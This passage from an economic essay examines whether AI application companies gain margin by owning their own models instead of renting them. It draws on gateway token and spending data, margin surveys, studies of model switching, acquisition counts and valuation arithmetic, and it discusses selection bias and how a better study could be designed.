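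Tunguz also argues that vertical integration is already consolidating margin. His evidence is a list of purchases, including the software companies CoreWeave bought and four businesses that Nebius, another GPU cloud, bought in 2026 for more than $1 billion. These purchases show what the buyers hoped to gain, but not whether they gained it. A company that owned both the inference and application layers would collect 64% of the $25, but that figure is just the sum of the two layers' separate shares, 24% and 40%, and includes no extra gain from owning both.

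### Most of the tokens, little of the money

Vercel runs a gateway that sends developers' requests to many companies' models. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, reports that open-weight models processed 56% of the gateway's tokens in August but received 14% of estimated spending. Vercel's own indexes, including *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), give figures for earlier months.

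| 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | nearly 9% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

By October the share of tokens had passed 70%, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

In August, closed models accounted for 44% of tokens and 86% of customer spending, and open-weight models accounted for the rest. A closed-model token therefore cost about 7.8 times as much on average as an open-weight one. The same work didn't necessarily cost 7.8 times as much, since customers may send their hardest tasks to closed models.

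Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that the gateway's average price per token fell by 23.2% in August. Customers' move to cheaper models can account for the whole drop, without any price cuts. If an open-weight token costs $1 and a closed one $7.80, the average is $5.35 with July's mix and $3.99 with August's, a fall of 25%.

The same caution applies to figures from Ramp, which handles business spending. Fortune (2026) reports that the price American businesses on Ramp pay per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents, while frontier models' share of use fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September. Ramp's chief economist said that tokens were starting to be priced more like a commodity. That may be happening, but a buyer who switches from an expensive model to a cheap one lowers the average price even if the markup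 on the expensive one stays the same.

The larger gap for studying value capture is that Vercel measures what its customers spend on models, not what they charge for their own products. The data therefore can't show whether an application company that cuts its model bill by 80% keeps the savings or loses them in a price war. Using an open-weight model also isn't the same as having an in-house one, because the company may still pay an outside host by the token.

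Vercel's customers are also unusual because they have already installed a tool that makes switching easy. Vercel itself benefits when developers want to switch. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran any open-weight model in June, so a minority of customers produced much of the volume. In July one model, DeepSeek's V4 Flash, handled nearly a fifth of all tokens (Vercel). Lambert, who maintains a dashboard of such figures, calls all measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026).

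### Surveys of margins

Two investment firms have published averages for AI companies. ICONIQ's January 2026 *State of AI* snapshot, a survey of around 300 software executives, put the average gross margin on AI products at 41% in 2024 and 45% in 2025, with 52% expected for 2026. Bessemer, which has invested in Anthropic, compared 20 successful start-ups in 2025. According to SaaStr, the fastest-growing group, which Bessemer calls "Supernovas", averaged a gross margin of about 25%, and many had negative margins. The steadier "Shooting Stars" averaged about 60%.

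These averages combine companies that own their models with companies that rent them. Bessemer sorted its start-ups by growth, and differences in growth could easily distort a comparison between owners and renters. Cursor grew extremely fast, had a negative margin and trained its own models. A sample with several companies like Cursor would make in-house models look harmful to margins, even if fast growth and flat pricing had caused the losses.

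Bessemer's sample is also too small to show whether owning a model affects margins. Suppose that gross margins have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and that ten of the 20 start-ups had in-house models. The difference between the two groups' average margins would have a standard error of about 13 points, so the gap would have to be about 27 points to be distinguishable from chance. With 100 companies in each group, a gap of about eight points would be enough.

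### How freely do companies switch models?

An application company has more bargaining power if it can leave its supplier. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied this using prices and token counts from OpenRouter and records of companies that use models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell access to models.

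In a comparison of 152 models that adjusted for benchmark scores and other features, open models were 87% cheaper than closed ones of similar measured ability. Yet open models had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. Either the benchmarks miss something that buyers value or buyers distrust open models. Open models' share also depends heavily on whose customers one counts. In the same month, they had less than 10% of Vercel's tokens.

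None of the ten most popular models in December 2025 had existed in February, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point during the year. If an application company had trained its own model in January, by December that model would have been competing with an almost entirely new set of models available to rent.

Individual companies switched much less than the rankings suggest. On Azure, slightly more than half used a single model in a given month. Most of those that used several gave more than 90% of their work to one. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimenting with the others. Azure offered few popular models besides OpenAI's at the time, so companies may have used competitors elsewhere.

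*Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025), a study from the consultancy Charles River Associates, surveyed organisations and found a very different result, with about 80% using more than one model. But the survey counts an organisation as using more than one if some employees use ChatGPT and others use Claude, while the Azure records count requests from a company's own software. The survey went to a Harvard institute's mailing list and only 0.5% responded, giving 323 usable replies, so it probably overrepresents people with a strong interest in AI.

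Under the Nash rule, a company can benefit from being able to switch even if it never does. The low rate of switching on Azure could therefore mean either that companies were stuck or that their suppliers gave them good enough terms to stay. Contract prices would help distinguish these explanations, but neither study includes them.

Demirer and colleagues also estimated how buyers respond when two hosts charge different prices for the same open model. A host that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens, so its revenue rises by about 1% before subtracting serving costs. Much of that increase is usage that other hosts lose, so if all hosts cut prices together, their combined revenue would probably fall in the short run. The saving would go to application companies or their customers.

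The number of serious competitors has grown. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) calculates that the Herfindahl index, which measures market concentration by summing the squares of firms' market shares, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. That is equivalent to going from about two equal-sized firms to about five. This added competition weakens the case for buying a model maker to avoid a double markup.

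The models people use differ greatly by field. On OpenRouter, programmers chose the most capable models on average, while requests classed as legal cost only 16 cents per million input tokens. A lot of legal work therefore seems not to need a leading model, although Harvey's customers clearly want something better than models at that price. How much a specialist depends on a leading model probably varies with the kind of customer it serves.

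### Who has been buying whom

Asoni and colleagues also counted acquisitions in the AI supply chain between 2015 and 2025. Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia made 88, and all other chip, computing and model companies made 102. Most of these acquisitions were vertical, and buyers most often bought application companies, which make up most of the potential targets. The study found about 1,600 application companies, 85 model makers, 30 computing companies, 20 chip designers and five chip manufacturers.

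Apple made 28 of the 88 purchases, more than twice as many as Nvidia or Microsoft, but still had to rent a leading model from Google. Google made 13 and built its most valuable layer, the TPU, itself. Counting acquisitions is therefore a poor way to measure how integrated a company is. It also misses deals like Google's licence for Windsurf's technology.

The study has no data on what the buyers earned. It offers the optimistic reading that many of these deals make each layer more competitive. That is plausible for cases such as Nvidia's support for CoreWeave, but the count can't test it. Three of the authors have advised technology companies on competition cases, including Microsoft, and Chiara Farronato joined an Anthropic advisory council after the research.

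### The share investors are paying for

Share prices are another kind of evidence because they reflect how much value investors expect model makers to capture. In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, Peterson (2026) calculates how much revenue OpenAI and Anthropic would need in ten years to justify their valuations ($852 billion for OpenAI in March and $965 billion for Anthropic in May). The answer depends on the return investors require and the share of revenue the companies eventually keep as cash.

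| | 15% return, 25% cash margin | 10% return, 40% cash margin |
|---|---|---|
| Combined revenue needed in year ten | $2.79 trillion | $733 billion |
| Share of $2 trillion in AI spending | 139.5% | 36.6% |
| Share of $5 trillion | 55.8% | 14.7% |
| Share of $10 trillion | 27.9% | 7.3% |

The spending totals are hypothetical and cover everything final customers pay for AI software and services, including finished work. Selling more tokens may not be enough to reach these shares. Peterson notes that OpenAI nearly doubled its tokens on Vercel's gateway between June and July, but their value at published prices rose only about 15%.

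A model maker can increase its share of spending by moving into services, but its margin will probably fall. Suppose a client pays $100 for a finished job, and $15 of that goes to the model maker, which keeps 40%, or $6, as profit. If the model maker did the whole job itself, it would earn $10 at a 10% margin but only $5 at a 5% margin. Peterson calculates that a service business the size of the consulting firm Accenture would supply only about 3% of the yearly cash that either company needs in the more demanding case.

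### Evidence from older industries

*Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* (Lafontaine and Slade, 2007) reviews studies of industries with decades of records and concludes that most integration decisions were efficient, for consumers as well as for the firms. This suggests that companies that integrate usually have a good reason. Companies that rent may have a good reason too, so the finding doesn't imply that they would do better by integrating.

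In *Vertical Integration and Input Flows*, Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson (2014) examined US census records of factory shipments. In firms that owned both a supplying plant and a plant that could use its products, roughly half of the supplying plants shipped nothing to the firm's own downstream plants. They suggest that firms own several stages mainly to share intangible inputs such as management skill. In support, they found that after a takeover, plants came to resemble their new owner's other plants.

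The finding fits some of what AI companies do. Google sells TPUs to Anthropic, and SpaceX valued Cursor partly because its data could help train Grok. The finding also means that owning two layers is weak evidence that a company avoids paying an outside supplier's markup. A study of AI companies would have to measure how much of their work runs on their own models.

*Who Profits from Innovation in Global Value Chains?* (Dedrick, Kraemer and Linden, 2010) examines how the value of electronic products was divided among the companies involved. Of the $299 price of a 2005 iPod, Apple kept about $80 as gross profit, and distributors and shops took about $75. Toshiba, which made the hard drive, the most expensive part, earned roughly $20. Notebook computer makers kept a smaller share of their products' value than Apple did, while Intel and Microsoft, which supplied the processor and operating system,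 earned high profits.

Apple controlled the iPod's design, software and music store but didn't own the factories, and several companies could make most of the parts. Notebook makers had to buy from two suppliers that were hard to replace. These results match Teece's prediction that the owner of the scarce complement gets the profit. But they come from a few products, and gross profit doesn't subtract Apple's spending on research and advertising.

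### Why none of this isolates the effect of integration

Companies that integrate differ from the rest before they integrate. Suppose that 20 of 100 application companies are strong and have 60% margins, the other 80 have 20% margins, and owning a model doesn't change either figure. Ten of the strong companies train a model because they can afford to, and ten of the weak ones also train one. The model owners then have average margins of 40%, and the companies that rent one average 25%. A survey would show margins 15 points higher for model owners, even though owning a model had no effect.

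The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Cursor declared "War Time" when its margin was negative, and Harvey launched Tenet after its own margin collapsed. Companies that are in trouble when they start building more of the stack will look worse than their competitors at first. They will then look better than they did before, because they are also limiting heavy users and changing their prices.

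Most samples leave out failures. Suppose ten companies rent models and earn $5 million a year each, while ten others train their own. Four of the second group earn $20 million each, and the other six lose $50 million each and close. A survey of the survivors would show model owners earning four times as much as renters, but the average across all ten owners is a loss of $22 million. Most samples also miss failed projects inside surviving companies, such as the earlier custom model that Harvey gave up.

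Comparisons across firms also depend on what counts as owning a model. *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* reviews the data on companies' use of AI and finds that some sources measure in-house development while others measure outsourcing, so they can support different conclusions. Harvey would count as an owner in one data set because of Tenet and as a renter in another because it still pays for Opus.

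### Do early margins predict anything?

Even a perfect comparison of today's margins might be a poor guide to who profits in the end. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in Cursor, makes this argument in response to critics of AI applications' low margins. It points out that people once dismissed Amazon, Netflix and Uber for the same reason.

a16z argues more specifically that application companies can improve their margins by limiting heavy users, sending easy requests to cheaper models and selling to large customers, much as Cursor did. They can also train their own models on information that model makers can't see, such as whether a programmer kept the code a model wrote. a16z concedes that low margins will sometimes put a company out of business and that a business with persistently low margins should be worth less.

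SaaStr, whose owners also invest in start-ups, replies that many application companies get little relief from cheaper tokens because each task needs more of them, as Harvey found. SaaStr reports that agents have multiplied the tokens used per task by 10 to 100 since December 2023, and that competition forces companies to offer agents. One company in its portfolio, with $100 million in annual revenue, planned to spend another $6 million on inference to get ahead of its rivals.

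Later results mostly support a16z's narrower claim. Anthropic's gross margin was −94% in 2024, when it spent $1.94 on computing for each dollar of revenue, and about 85% in early 2026. Replit, a coding company that rents leading models, raised its margin from −14% to 36% during 2025 after it replaced a flat charge of 25 cents a task with prices of up to $2 for complex tasks. But early margins also failed to predict trouble. Harvey's was around 50% a few months before it fell to −50%. SaaStr itself relayed a projection that Cursor's margin would rise from 74% to 85% by 2027, but The Information reported that same winter that the margin was −23%.

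The examples of Amazon and Netflix are much weaker evidence, because a16z picked them knowing they had succeeded. A fair test would take every company that had low margins at the same age and count how many recovered. That count isn't possible yet for AI. Demirer and colleagues, in the 2026 version of their article (quoted in asator's *KI ist anders*), describe the applications that turn models into usable products as still "in their infancy" in most industries.

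### A study that would do better

A better study would start with a list of application companies made before anyone knew how they would turn out, such as all those that raised their first outside money in 2023 and 2024. It would follow every company on the list, including those that closed or sold themselves cheaply. Researchers would need confidential accounts and would have to apply the same definitions to every company, counting all inference for paying customers as a direct cost and spreading the cost of training over each model's useful life. The main measure would be the return on all the capital invested, and gross margin would be secondary.

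Researchers would also need something unrelated to companies' strength that pushed some of them towards or away from owning a model. For petrol stations, economists could use laws in some American states that banned oil refiners from running them. Vita (2000), in *Regulatory Restrictions on Vertical Integration and Control*, compared states with and without these bans and estimated that they raised prices by two to three cents a gallon.

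Restrictions on Chinese models could serve the same purpose. Suppose Congress barred federal contractors from using software built on these models. Application companies with in-house models built on Chinese ones would have to replace them if many of their clients were federal contractors, while similar companies with other clients could keep theirs. If profit per $100 of sales fell from $40 to $28 in the first group and from $40 to $36 in the second, the ban would have cost the first group $8 per $100 of sales. If only half of that group went back to renting models and the ban hurt no other companies, losing the in-house model would have cost that half an average of $16 per $100 of sales. The estimate would be too high if federal contractors also stopped buying AI products because of the ban.

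A sudden release of a strong open-weight model would affect more companies, and would benefit some fields more than others, but its effects would be harder to interpret. Companies that rent models would have a better alternative, so their bills might fall even if they didn't adopt the new model. The study would then combine the gain from owning a model with the gain from being able to threaten to switch to one.

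A company could answer part of this question itself by randomly assigning half its customers to its in-house model and the rest to a rented one for several months, then comparing costs, complaints, renewals and the prices customers accept. Random assignment would keep stronger customers from being concentrated in either group. The trial would not measure any discount the supplier offered for fear of losing the business, because the company would get that discount whichever model a customer used.
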